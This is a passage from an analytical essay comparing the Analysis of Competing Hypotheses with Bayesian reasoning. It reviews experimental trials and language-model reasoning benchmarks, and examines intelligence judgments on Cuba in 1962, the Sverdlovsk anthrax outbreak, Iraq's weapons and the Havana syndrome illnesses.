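| Chance of a clean inspection | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of an accusation | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| Product of the three | 0.075 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Probability after both | 27% | 51% | 22% |

The fences and the denial would multiply every column by the same number, so they cancel out.

Bayes' rule makes defensive research the least likely of the three explanations, although it ranked first in the matrix. The evidence more than doubled its probability, from 10% to 22%, but that probability started low. Step 2 of ACH does tell analysts to list their assumptions, so an analyst could add a row saying that few plants do this kind of research. But that row would add only one more mark against defensive research, leaving the three explanations tied.

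### What counting contrary evidence leaves out

A mark also shows little about how strong an item of evidence is. An analyst might write "inconsistent" whether the inspectors had a 5% or a 95% chance of finding weapons work, but the final probability of such work would be 42% in the first case and 4% in the second.

Software for ACH partly corrects this by giving each mark a weight. In one common scheme, a contrary item takes between half a point and four points off an explanation's score, depending on how inconsistent, reliable and relevant the analyst thinks it is. Supporting evidence still scores zero. An explanation with four strong items in its favour and one strong item against it will therefore rank below an explanation with almost no evidence either way and one weak item against it.

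The weights also create disagreements unrelated to the case. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and that three items count more heavily against explanation B. "Inconsistent" subtracts one point and "very inconsistent" subtracts two, so A loses five points. The first analyst uses "very inconsistent" freely and applies it to all three items against B, so B loses six points and the analyst prefers A. The second applies it to two of the three, so B loses five points and the explanations tie. The third saves it for extreme cases and applies it to none of them, so B loses three points and the analyst prefers B.

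Heuer justified the focus on contrary evidence by comparing it with science, where researchers can refute a theory but never finally prove it. The comparison works for general laws, since one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But "This plant makes weapons" is a claim about one place, and hardly any single observation could refute it. Bayes' rule gives no special status to contrary evidence, since a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds by the same factor that a ratio of one third lowers them.

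Counting also goes wrong when items depend on one another. If the exile group's report and the newspaper story each had its own row, vaccines would have three items against them instead of one. An analyst could also record an inspection of five buildings as one row or as five, and ACH gives no guidance on which is right. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

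If the government knows that analysts look for contrary evidence, it can supply some. It could show visitors a working vaccine line and a list of hospital customers, and the analyst would mark each as evidence against weapons. An analyst who uses probabilities instead has to estimate how often a weapons plant could stage such a display. If a vaccine factory could produce it 90% of the time and a weapons plant 45% of the time, the display would halve the odds of weapons work relative to vaccines, which is far from refuting it. Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could fake each item and, in step 6, checking whether the other government knew about the source. These precautions help only if the analyst uses them to change the marks.

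The rule of least contrary evidence has another weakness, especially for hidden activities, because an explanation that includes perfect concealment will always do well by it. If the matrix included a fourth explanation, that the plant makes weapons and hides them too well for any inspector to find, it would tie for first place because it is consistent with the fences, the clean inspection, the accusation and the denial.

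To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst has to divide the 20% between well-hidden and badly hidden weapons work, which avoids the problem. If each gets 10%, a clean inspection rules out the badly hidden work and raises the probability of well-hidden work to only 11%, so the total probability of weapons work still falls.

### Trials with analysts and volunteers

Intelligence agencies widely adopted Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) before anyone had tested it much. In the best-known trial, experimenters randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. Half had just received ACH training and had to use it. The others could work as they liked and received the training afterwards.

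The analysts read about a detained man from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also read about 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothes. They learned how common each characteristic was in each tribe and which ones the man had, then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The experimenters treated the characteristics as independent and calculated the right answers as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

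| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three differences were not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that ACH does harm. The last row shows a clear benefit. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising diagnostic evidence, which is what the matrix is for. But this didn't make their probabilities more accurate, perhaps because the count discards much of what they had learned.

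*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the notes the same 50 analysts wrote while working. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and most of them counted supporting as well as contrary evidence. Four fifths of the untrained group drew their own matrix. The trial therefore compared trained matrix users with largely self-taught ones, which may have hidden some benefit of using a matrix. Dhami and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a preferred answer, and signs that it might increase inconsistency and error. Since both sets of results come from the same people, they count as one trial.

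Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In a separate trial with 191 law students, those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias gave similar ratings of a suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the task more like intelligence work. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence on each suspect was a background check, with one of the two possibilities marked "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants, with Admiralty ratings such as A1 or F3. Participants had first given the probabilities they took these words and ratings to mean, so the experimenters could check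 whether each person's conclusions followed from that person's own reading of the evidence, even though the cases had no right answers.

Using ACH did not make people more consistent by any of the main tests. In both groups, the probabilities people gave the two explanations added up to 113% to 121% on average, instead of 100%. Both groups were also too cautious. After the experimenters corrected the totals, people's answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, while applying Bayes' rule to their own figures would have put them 33 points away. When the same evidence appeared in two cases with the roles swapped, ACH users' answers differed slightly more between the cases than the other group's did, though this gap was of borderline statistical significance.

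Their most useful finding is that people gave weight to evidence that was not diagnostic. An informant's claim that someone thought was as likely to be false as true should not have favoured either explanation, but in the ACH matrices it still had about 32% as much effect as a claim the person considered certain. People apparently gave credit to whatever the informant asserted. Someone filling in a matrix for the plant could similarly count the fences as evidence of weapons because the exiles had mentioned them, even after agreeing that vaccine factories have fences too.

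A 2024 experiment tested the layout of the matrix by giving 161 university staff and students two explanations and 12 items of evidence, with the explanations in columns as Heuer recommends, in rows, or in ordinary text. The researchers designed the main task so that people who relied only on supporting evidence would choose one explanation, and people who considered contrary evidence would choose the other. Putting the explanations in rows reduced reliance on supporting evidence alone, but Heuer's layout did not. In a second study, most of the Dutch military analysts tested did not show the bias that ACH is meant to correct.

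None of these trials supports the claim that ACH makes analysts more accurate. But participants were given the explanations, so the trials did not test whether step 1 helps people think of the right one. If nobody thinks of defensive research as an explanation for the guarded plant, analysts cannot assign it a 22% probability.

### What made the analysts more accurate

In the trial with 50 analysts, two simple calculations improved accuracy more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, and averaging just three analysts' answers achieved most of that further reduction.

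These improvements look less impressive when compared with some very simple answers. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of about 13.5 points. Using each tribe's share of the population and ignoring all 12 clues would have produced an error of about 9.5. The average of 50 analysts' corrected answers was barely more accurate than the population figures alone. The experimenters acknowledge that averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, although only averaging the analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes.

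The population shares are the prior probabilities in this task. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the analysts who used ACH were less likely than the others to use these shares. A method that draws attention to the evidence may lead analysts to neglect the prior, and here the prior alone would have been more accurate than most analysts' judgments.

### Audit trails and teamwork

Heuer claimed less for the procedure than some of his followers did. He wrote that there is "no guarantee" of a correct answer, though he thought the procedure improved the odds. He also valued the matrix as an audit trail, a record of what the analyst considered and how it led to the conclusion. If two people disagree about the guarded plant, they can compare their matrices to see whether they disagree about the inspection or the defector, and then discuss that.

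The trials hardly tested these benefits. The British analysts worked alone, on a single page of precise figures, whereas Heuer wanted a varied group to list the explanations. Defenders of ACH can also object that real cases have vague evidence and no agreed list of explanations. The experimenters reply that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. But a matrix might help someone who has to keep track of hundreds of reports, even though it adds little when there are only twelve clues on one page. Nobody has shown that it does help, and the agencies that train people to use ACH should be the ones to test it.

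The method takes time, and a neat matrix may make a weak conclusion look more thorough than it is, though some of the trainers the experimenters had worked with thought there was nothing to lose by using it. An analyst can also keep an audit trail without counting marks. A table of probabilities, like the one for Bayes' rule above, shows just as clearly where two people disagree.

Developers have begun to build such records into tools that use language models. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and tests both against a collection of documents. One model maps the arguments in the documents, and another answers the analyst's questions. The paper evaluates the tool through worked scenarios and expert comments, which can show whether it meets a need experts recognise, but not whether it makes their judgments more accurate.

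Developers can test a model's audit trail more directly than analysts can test their own. For Heuer's sixth step, a developer can change an item in the file, such as how much of the plant the inspectors saw, and check whether the model's answer changes, while an analyst can only try to imagine having read a different file.

### Murder mysteries

Structured comparison helps models on some tasks. *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (Lee, Kang and Shin, 2026) tested ten models on short murder mysteries. Its framework, PRISM, takes a model through steps based on investigators' methods. PRISM outperformed existing general-purpose reasoning strategies on all ten models, large and small.

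Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the framework to see which ones mattered. Filtering out irrelevant information produced some of the improvement, and organising the case around hypotheses accounted for 89% of the rest. For example, if filtering alone had raised a model's score by five points and the full method had raised it by fifteen, organising the case around hypotheses would account for about nine of the other ten. They conclude that telling a model what to analyse works better than having it try more lines of reasoning.

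The mysteries suit this method unusually well. They come from *MuSR* (2023), a set of puzzles that a program builds from a few facts about each suspect. The murderer has a motive, the means and an opportunity. An innocent suspect lacks one of these and instead has a fact that only looks suspicious, such as belonging to a gang. The program then hides the facts in a story, so a suspect's opportunity might appear only as a remark about having a key to the study. A table with a column for each suspect and a row for each kind of fact therefore nearly reconstructs the puzzle's answer key. The gang membership, like the fences around the plant, looks suspicious but doesn't prove anything.

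Detective puzzles also show why an early guess can be harmful. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Awareness before Action*, report that a model which forms a hypothesis before it has all the premises can carry an error through the rest of its reasoning. Their method makes the model assemble the established facts, turn gaps into questions, and work through those questions before it decides. It achieved the best results on the puzzles at all three levels of difficulty. Heuer made a similar complaint about analysts who start with a favourite explanation, although a real file, unlike the puzzles, may not contain a solution.

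### Accident reports and open-ended hypotheses

The results are much less consistent when the model has to think of the explanations itself. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, HypoArena, from 988 real documents, including scientific papers, company filings and official accident investigations. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once when it could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH.

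Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into chess-style ratings. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and its share of wins from about 12% to 21%. They lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rating by nearly 60 points and its share of wins from about 72% to 57%. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

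Zhong and colleagues describe the effect as dependent on the model, but their ratings also show a pattern across subjects:

| Subject | Models that did better with the techniques, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 2 |
| Social science | 4 |
| Machine learning | 5 |
| IT failures | 10 |
| Financial analysis | 11 |
| Accident investigation | 12 |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 75 to 129 points in the three scientific subjects but only 9 to 18 in the others. The scientific subjects asked for a single hypothesis, while the others allowed several. That may explain much of the difference, because a technique for generating alternatives helps little when a model can submit only one. The question about the guarded plant is more like an accident investigation than a biology paper, so the smaller losses in the other subjects are more encouraging for it than the overall average.

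Some models also identified several plausible explanations during the intermediate steps but left most of them out of the final answer. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. A model could make the same mistake with the plant by considering defensive research in its notes and then telling the user only about weapons and vaccines. Heuer's seventh step is meant to prevent this.

### Why neither test settles the question for secrets

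The murder mysteries and HypoArena measure different things. In a mystery, the model has a list of suspects and scores a point for naming the murderer. In HypoArena, it earns a good rating if the judge finds its hypotheses well grounded, distinct and useful, whether or not they are true. The judge rated three models' direct answers above hypotheses drawn from the original experts' documents. Human experts ranked the models much as the judge did, which supports using the ratings to measure quality, but not truth. PRISM also prescribes a fixed structure, while HypoArena let each model choose its own techniques, so poor choices could have caused some of the losses.

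Neither set of cases resembles a well-kept secret. The mysteries are invented, and their text contains the facts needed to solve them. HypoArena's accident investigators could examine wreckage and maintenance records, and the benchmark includes only cases with a published report. Models don't have to give a probability in either test, so a model could do well on both and still call weapons work at the plant "almost certain".

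The test on old secrets proposed earlier would be more relevant, especially if the researchers added false contrary evidence, such as forged vaccine orders, to some of the files. Each model would answer once directly, once using ACH and once using a table of probabilities, assigning a probability to every explanation each time. Comparing the scores would show whether listing the alternatives helps on this kind of question, and whether counting the evidence against each one cancels that benefit.

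## Where intelligence analysis failed

Three well-known disputes over hidden activities arose before the US set its standards for analytic writing in 2007. US intelligence agencies were wrong about Soviet missiles in Cuba and about Iraq's weapons. They were right about an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, though partly for bad reasons, while some respected outside scientists found the false Soviet explanation plausible. A fourth dispute, about unexplained illnesses among US officials, arose after 2007 and is still open.

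### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began unloading large quantities of weapons in Cuba. In a joint estimate on 19 September, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), US intelligence agencies concluded that the weapons were mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that nuclear missile bases there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites near San Cristóbal.

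In their conclusions, the agencies gave no odds for missiles and judged only that a submarine base was more likely. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* summarised the judgment on missiles as "unlikely". Sherman Kent, whose office wrote the estimate, remembered it as "highly unlikely" in his 1964 defence, *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. On the current British scale, those terms mean 25–35% and 10–20%. The two insiders described the office's most important judgment differently even though Kent had spent a decade trying to fix the meaning of such words.

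On 19 September there was no direct evidence of missiles in Cuba. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), an internal review by the CIA officer Richard Lehman, reconstructed the Soviet timetable. The first missile equipment probably landed on 7 or 8 September and reached San Cristóbal around 17 September, the earliest it could have been photographed there. American planes had last photographed western Cuba on 29 August. Those photographs therefore had almost no chance of showing missiles, and the lack of missiles in them was no evidence about what Moscow was planning.

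The CIA's files held 211 reports from witnesses on the ground of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all false or mistaken. From August 1962 the agency's analysts therefore had to check any such report against aerial photographs before publishing it. But two incidents involving U-2s elsewhere had made officials nervous, and after a White House meeting on 10 September planners kept the flights away from Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles, which stood around the areas where the Soviets were about to build ballistic missile sites. Most of the analysts lacked the clearance to know about the flight plans, so they waited for photographs without knowing that the flights were avoiding those areas.

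Analysts still found the missiles. Two observers saw convoys on 12 and 17 September, and their reports reached Washington on 21 and 27 September. The details matched so well that analysts suspected both people had seen the same convoy. By 3 October they had marked San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site, which led to the successful flight. They were right to judge the two reports on their content and not dismiss them for resembling 211 bad ones.

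The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected missiles from the start. On holiday in France, he cabled that he found it hard to explain such expensive air defences unless they were meant to hide something that would come later. But the defences were fairly weak evidence of nuclear missiles, because Moscow had supplied similar anti-aircraft missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia without sending nuclear missiles there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviets would build these defences 90% of the time if they planned to send nuclear missiles and 45% of the time if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a probability of 10% to about 18%. McCone called his suspicion a hunch, and his advice to fly over Cuba more often was right at either probability.

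### Kent's defence of the estimate

Kent argued that no method could have done much better. Without direct evidence, his analysts had looked at how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and how strongly Americans felt about Cuba, and concluded that Moscow would not take such a risk. He wrote that they "missed the Soviet decision" because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He found some comfort in the outcome, since Washington had reacted as his analysts expected and Khrushchev had misjudged that reaction.

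He also defended the decision to commit to an answer. Analysts could have written that the Soviets might do one thing or another, but that would have helped no one. They could also have predicted the worst, but he thought officials would then either stop listening or get scared and do something drastic.

This is persuasive about the lack of evidence, but not about the assumptions. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's own journal, Smith (2007) points out that nobody seems to have tested the belief that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. Khrushchev also thought he could avoid the risk, because he expected that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were working. Raymond Garthoff similarly blames a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that the analysts underestimated how much the Soviets wanted the missiles for defence and deterrence.

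The estimate's account of "Soviet practice to date" was also outdated. Lehman noted that a month earlier, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. That was a smaller risk than the one in Cuba, but it broke the pattern the estimate relied on.

The analysts also reasoned that a missile base would need a conspicuously larger Soviet force than the 4,000 people they believed were in Cuba. In an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), the political scientist Amy Zegart reports that the true number was 41,900, and that US intelligence didn't learn the full size of the force for another 25 years. The failure to detect more troops seemed like strong evidence against missiles only because the analysts had overestimated their chance of noticing them.

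Smith suggests that analysis of competing hypotheses might have helped, but it probably would not have changed the ranking. An analyst filling in a matrix on 19 September would have counted Soviet precedent and the fear of American retaliation as evidence against missiles, and would have had almost no evidence against the defensive explanation. Stating the odds and the main assumption would have been more useful. Kent saw a choice between a firm answer and a list of possibilities, but the estimate could instead have said "about 15%, if Moscow expects us to react."

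### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a disease that mostly affects livestock. The city had a military biological facility, Compound 19. US analysts wanted to know whether the anthrax had leaked from it, and whether the Soviets were breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified files, the first public reports came from a Russian émigré newspaper. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. The official judgments became firmer within months, and later shifted again:

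| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | CIA | Insufficient evidence to blame an illegal store of biological agent |
| 1980 | CIA | Evidence of an accident with such an agent is circumstantial but "compelling" |
| March 1980 | Joint committee, with the State Department dissenting | "High probability" that a weapons programme is still active there |
| October 1981 | Summary, apparently by an army office | "High probability" that some anthrax remains for weapons; an active programme is "possible" |

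In the last row, the writer attributes the judgment to a working group of the same committee, but the likelihood of an active programme has dropped from highly probable to possible. Readers who saw only one of the two documents would have very different ideas of what the experts thought, depending on which one they saw.

The March judgment comes from the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. One of its arguments was that Soviet officials had kept silent, although they usually announced natural epidemics. Like Flyorov's inference from the physics journals, this argument could be sound, but only if silence would have been unusual after a natural outbreak. Meselson (1988) wrote in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that Soviet policy for years had been not to release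 even ordinary health statistics. If so, silence was likely after a natural outbreak too, and gave the committee little evidence about the cause.

Days after the committee's assessment, the Soviet government attributed the outbreak to people eating meat from infected animals. This was a reasonable alternative because anthrax was common in the region's livestock. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the CIA on the case in 1980, thought that neither side's account fitted the evidence.

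His main difficulty was that new cases had appeared for about six weeks, while textbooks gave the incubation period of inhaled anthrax as a few days. A cloud of spores would disperse like smoke, so everyone it infected should have fallen ill within about a week. The CIA's group attributed the later cases to a second wave, in which people ate cattle that had swallowed spores from the ground. That would have caused intestinal anthrax, but none of the CIA's witnesses had described a case of it. Meselson recalls in *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad* (2001) that this made him doubt whether the witnesses could tell the two forms of the disease apart.

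He was right that there had been no second wave. The textbooks were wrong about the incubation period. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s had shown that spores could stay alive in the lungs for weeks, with incubation periods of up to about 90 days. Both sides had overlooked these published results, which would have resolved the puzzle.

In 1988 Soviet doctors who had treated the victims toured the United States with autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson wrote in a newsletter that their account was "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and the newsletter's editorial called the American evidence "largely discredited". In 1989 Meselson told Congress that the weight of the available evidence favoured infected meat as the cause.

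Meselson has since objected to the claim that he endorsed the Soviet story, because he always called for independent scientists to visit the city. His objection is fair, and he eventually led the visit that settled the matter. But he seems to have given the doctors' account too much weight. It was detailed and coherent, but a government that controls the evidence can make a false story coherent too. The account came from officials of the accused government, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records that might have contradicted it.

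Although the American agencies were right about one Soviet biological weapon, the sceptics also had good reason to distrust them, because they were wrong about another. A 1982 US estimate concluded that the Soviets had supplied toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. According to Meselson, the US Army's laboratory found none of the alleged toxins in more than 200 samples, and his team traced the yellow spots to bee droppings.

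### What the wind showed

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region, admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, but he gave no details. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues proved it in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They used interviews, gravestones and a list of the dead compiled from KGB records to work out where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty had probably been within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, starting at Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

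Weather records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of Monday 2 April, the first day on which army reservists who later fell ill had attended classes inside the strip. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings. There is no reason for cases caused by infected meat to line up with the wind, so this evidence distinguished between the two explanations far better than anything either side had in 1980. Autopsy material also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

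The agencies' main conclusion was therefore correct, but several of their arguments were not:

- The CIA had stressed that the Soviets used soldiers almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues found that the military took little or no part in the public health measures.
- Early reports described an explosion and perhaps a thousand deaths. About 66 people are known to have died, and the cause was a missing filter that workers had failed to replace, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.
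- The joint committee argued that so many victims implied more anthrax than peaceful research would need. US military analysts later put the release at up to 10 kilograms, but Meselson and colleagues calculated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

American weapons experts ridiculed the low figure, and the dispute over the quantity was never fully settled. If the low figure is right, the number of deaths did not prove that there was a weapons programme, because a defensive laboratory might also have a gram of spores. The programme did exist, however. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said after defecting that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The 1980 assessment reached the right conclusion through reasoning that was partly wrong, and anyone who judged it only by its conclusion would miss the error.

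### Iraq's weapons, 2002

By 2002 UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years, and intelligence agencies had little recent evidence about its weapons. They did know that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme much more advanced than Western intelligence had expected, and Iraq had not admitted to making biological weapons until 1995. This history justified a high prior probability that Iraq was hiding something again.

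In an October 2002 national estimate written in about three weeks, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department doubted it.

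The claim about biological weapons relied heavily on one man, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence about truck-mounted laboratories that could make biological weapons. The Germans passed around a hundred reports to the Americans but would not let them question him. Only one American official met him before the war, and came away with doubts.

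A US presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman later found that almost all the evidence for the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. A few other sources seemed to confirm his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already concluded in May 2002 that one of them, who came through an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. The warning did not reach the people writing the estimate, and they used his report.

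Satellite images had also shown a wall where Curveball described trucks driving in and out of a building. According to the commission, analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. The wall should have counted at least a little against his story. In 2004 the CIA finally interviewed Curveball and withdrew his reports, and in 2011 he admitted to a British newspaper that he had made the story up.

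UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 visits before the invasion the following March. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no sign of revived weapons programmes. Senior US officials presented the lack of discoveries as evidence that Iraq was hiding things well, and the agencies did not revise their estimate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the history alone justified a 70% probability of an active biological programme, and that Curveball's story had a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they would give a probability of about 88%. Without his story, it would still be 70%. If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding such a programme, their failure to find one would lower the probability from 70% to 54%. If they had an 80% chance, it would fall to 32%. Discrediting Curveball would therefore have made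 the analysts less sure, but only the inspections could have changed their minds before the war.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American search team, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Saddam had stayed vague about this partly because he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

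### Lost caveats and the three inquiries

The public never saw most of the doubts that the analysts did express. In the classified estimate, the agencies acknowledged having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile before giving its probable size. The version published that October gave a size without the warning. It also dropped "we judge" from many sentences, which made opinions look like facts, and left out the names of the agencies that disagreed.

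Britain had published its own dossier in September. A committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler later found that the dossier had omitted the underlying assessments' warnings about thin evidence. Readers could easily have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. The dossier also included a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining what kind of weapons these were. The committee considered this a mistake but found no deliberate distortion.

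The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the October estimate's main judgments. It blamed groupthink, a shared presumption that led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof and to play down contrary evidence. It also criticised them for basing one uncertain judgment on another without accounting for the added uncertainty. If a conclusion needs three independent claims all to be true, and each is 80% likely, it has about a 51% chance of being right.

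The Robb-Silberman commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Neither American inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, though the commission acknowledged that the atmosphere before the war had discouraged scepticism. Its mandate did not allow it to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence, so it did not determine whether the White House had exaggerated the estimate.

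### Unexplained illnesses among US officials

In late 2016, American diplomats and spies in Havana began to report sudden pressure in the head, strange sounds, dizziness and lasting problems with memory and balance. Colleagues in other countries later described similar experiences, and the number of reports passed a thousand. Many victims believed that a foreign government had attacked them with some kind of energy weapon.

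The medical evidence was mixed. In 2020 a committee of the US National Academies considered pulsed radio-frequency energy the most plausible explanation for some cases. In 2022 a panel of experts working for the intelligence agencies also found it plausible for a subset. But in 2024 the US National Institutes of Health scanned a group of patients and found no consistent brain injury, although their symptoms were real and sometimes severe. How strongly the scan results count against an attack depends on how likely a weapon was to leave damage that scans can detect.

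The agencies' March 2023 assessment followed the new standards closely. Five of the seven agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. The other two judged it "unlikely", with low confidence because of gaps in the evidence.

In January 2025, five US intelligence agencies still judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor was responsible for the reported Havana syndrome incidents. Another agency now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people affected. One more saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. These last two agencies had low confidence in their judgments. On ODNI's scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "roughly even chance"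 means 45–55%.

The agencies may have disagreed less than this suggests, because they were answering different questions. Suppose there were 1,500 reports, and each independently had a one in 2,000 chance of being an attack. Almost every report would then have some other cause, but the chance that at least one was an attack would be 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,500, or about 53%. Two analysts could agree on every number and still choose very different words if one was asked what explains the reports and the other was asked whether anyone was ever attacked.

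A House of Representatives subcommittee was much more critical. In December 2024 its Republican chairman released an interim report that called the production of the 2023 assessment irregular and said foreign involvement in some cases looked increasingly likely. In January 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon had spent more than a year testing a pulsed-radio-wave device that US investigators had bought in an undercover operation. The device contained some Russian parts. Officials still disagreed about whether it was connected to the illnesses, and the January 2025 assessment was still the agencies' latest published position.

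If the report is accurate, the device weakens one argument against an attack, which is that no portable weapon of this kind could exist. The device is much weaker evidence that somebody used one on American officials. Nobody can yet say whether the 2023 judgment was a failure or a success.

### What the standards changed

The 2007 standards were mainly a response to Iraq and the attacks of September 2001. A 2004 law created ODNI and required it to set rules for sound analysis. Many of the rules address faults that the inquiries found. Analysts must now describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain how sure they are. The agencies that collect intelligence must also review the sources used in national estimates, a requirement that would have given someone a formal reason to object to Curveball.

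Cuba and Sverdlovsk had much less direct influence on the rules, although the analysis in both cases had some of the same faults. Analysts working on Cuba in 1962 did not test an important assumption, and those working on Sverdlovsk in 1980 relied on an unproven estimate of quantity. The State Department's recorded dissent in 1980 shows that some of the habits the rules recommend are older than the rules.

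The standards let outsiders see, in 2023 and 2025, how many agencies disagreed about the illnesses, how likely each side thought an attack was, and how confident they were. In 2002 outsiders could see very little such detail. But even with the standards, the agencies did not reach agreement or find the cause of the illnesses.

US intelligence has also made clear mistakes under the standards. In 2021 it overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive, and in 2022 it expected the Ukrainian army to do much worse against Russia than it did. Both questions were closer to mysteries than to secrets, since the answers depended on how soldiers would behave once the fighting started, and rules about sourcing can do little to help analysts predict that.

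### Poor method, political pressure or misleading evidence

After each failure, critics tend to blame the analysts' methods or the politicians, and the analysts tend to blame the evidence. Each of the three affected something different.

Misleading evidence best explains why the agencies favored the wrong conclusion. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq case, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. Pressure from Washington does not easily explain why intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had some of the weapons. Misleading evidence also best explains the error about Cuba, where even McCone had only a hunch.

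This explanation is convenient for the agencies, but it accounts for only part of the failure. The evidence on Iraq's nuclear programme did not mislead the State Department's analysts, and nothing in it required the CIA to keep using a source it had never met or to let a fabricator's report back into the file. Poor methods turned a reasonable suspicion into near-certainty. Cuba is a milder example, because an honest estimate of 15% would still have pointed to the wrong conclusion but would have given officials a reason to keep looking.

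Political pressure probably did most of its harm before and after the analysis. In 1962 fear of another U-2 incident determined where the planes flew, and worry about leaks led to a ban on mentioning possible offensive missiles in the CIA's publications. Lehman thought that without the ban Kennedy might have heard about San Cristóbal more than a week earlier. In 2002 the governments dropped the caveats from what they published, partly because they needed to persuade the public. Honest analysts can still have too little evidence to work with, or lose control of their conclusions afterwards.

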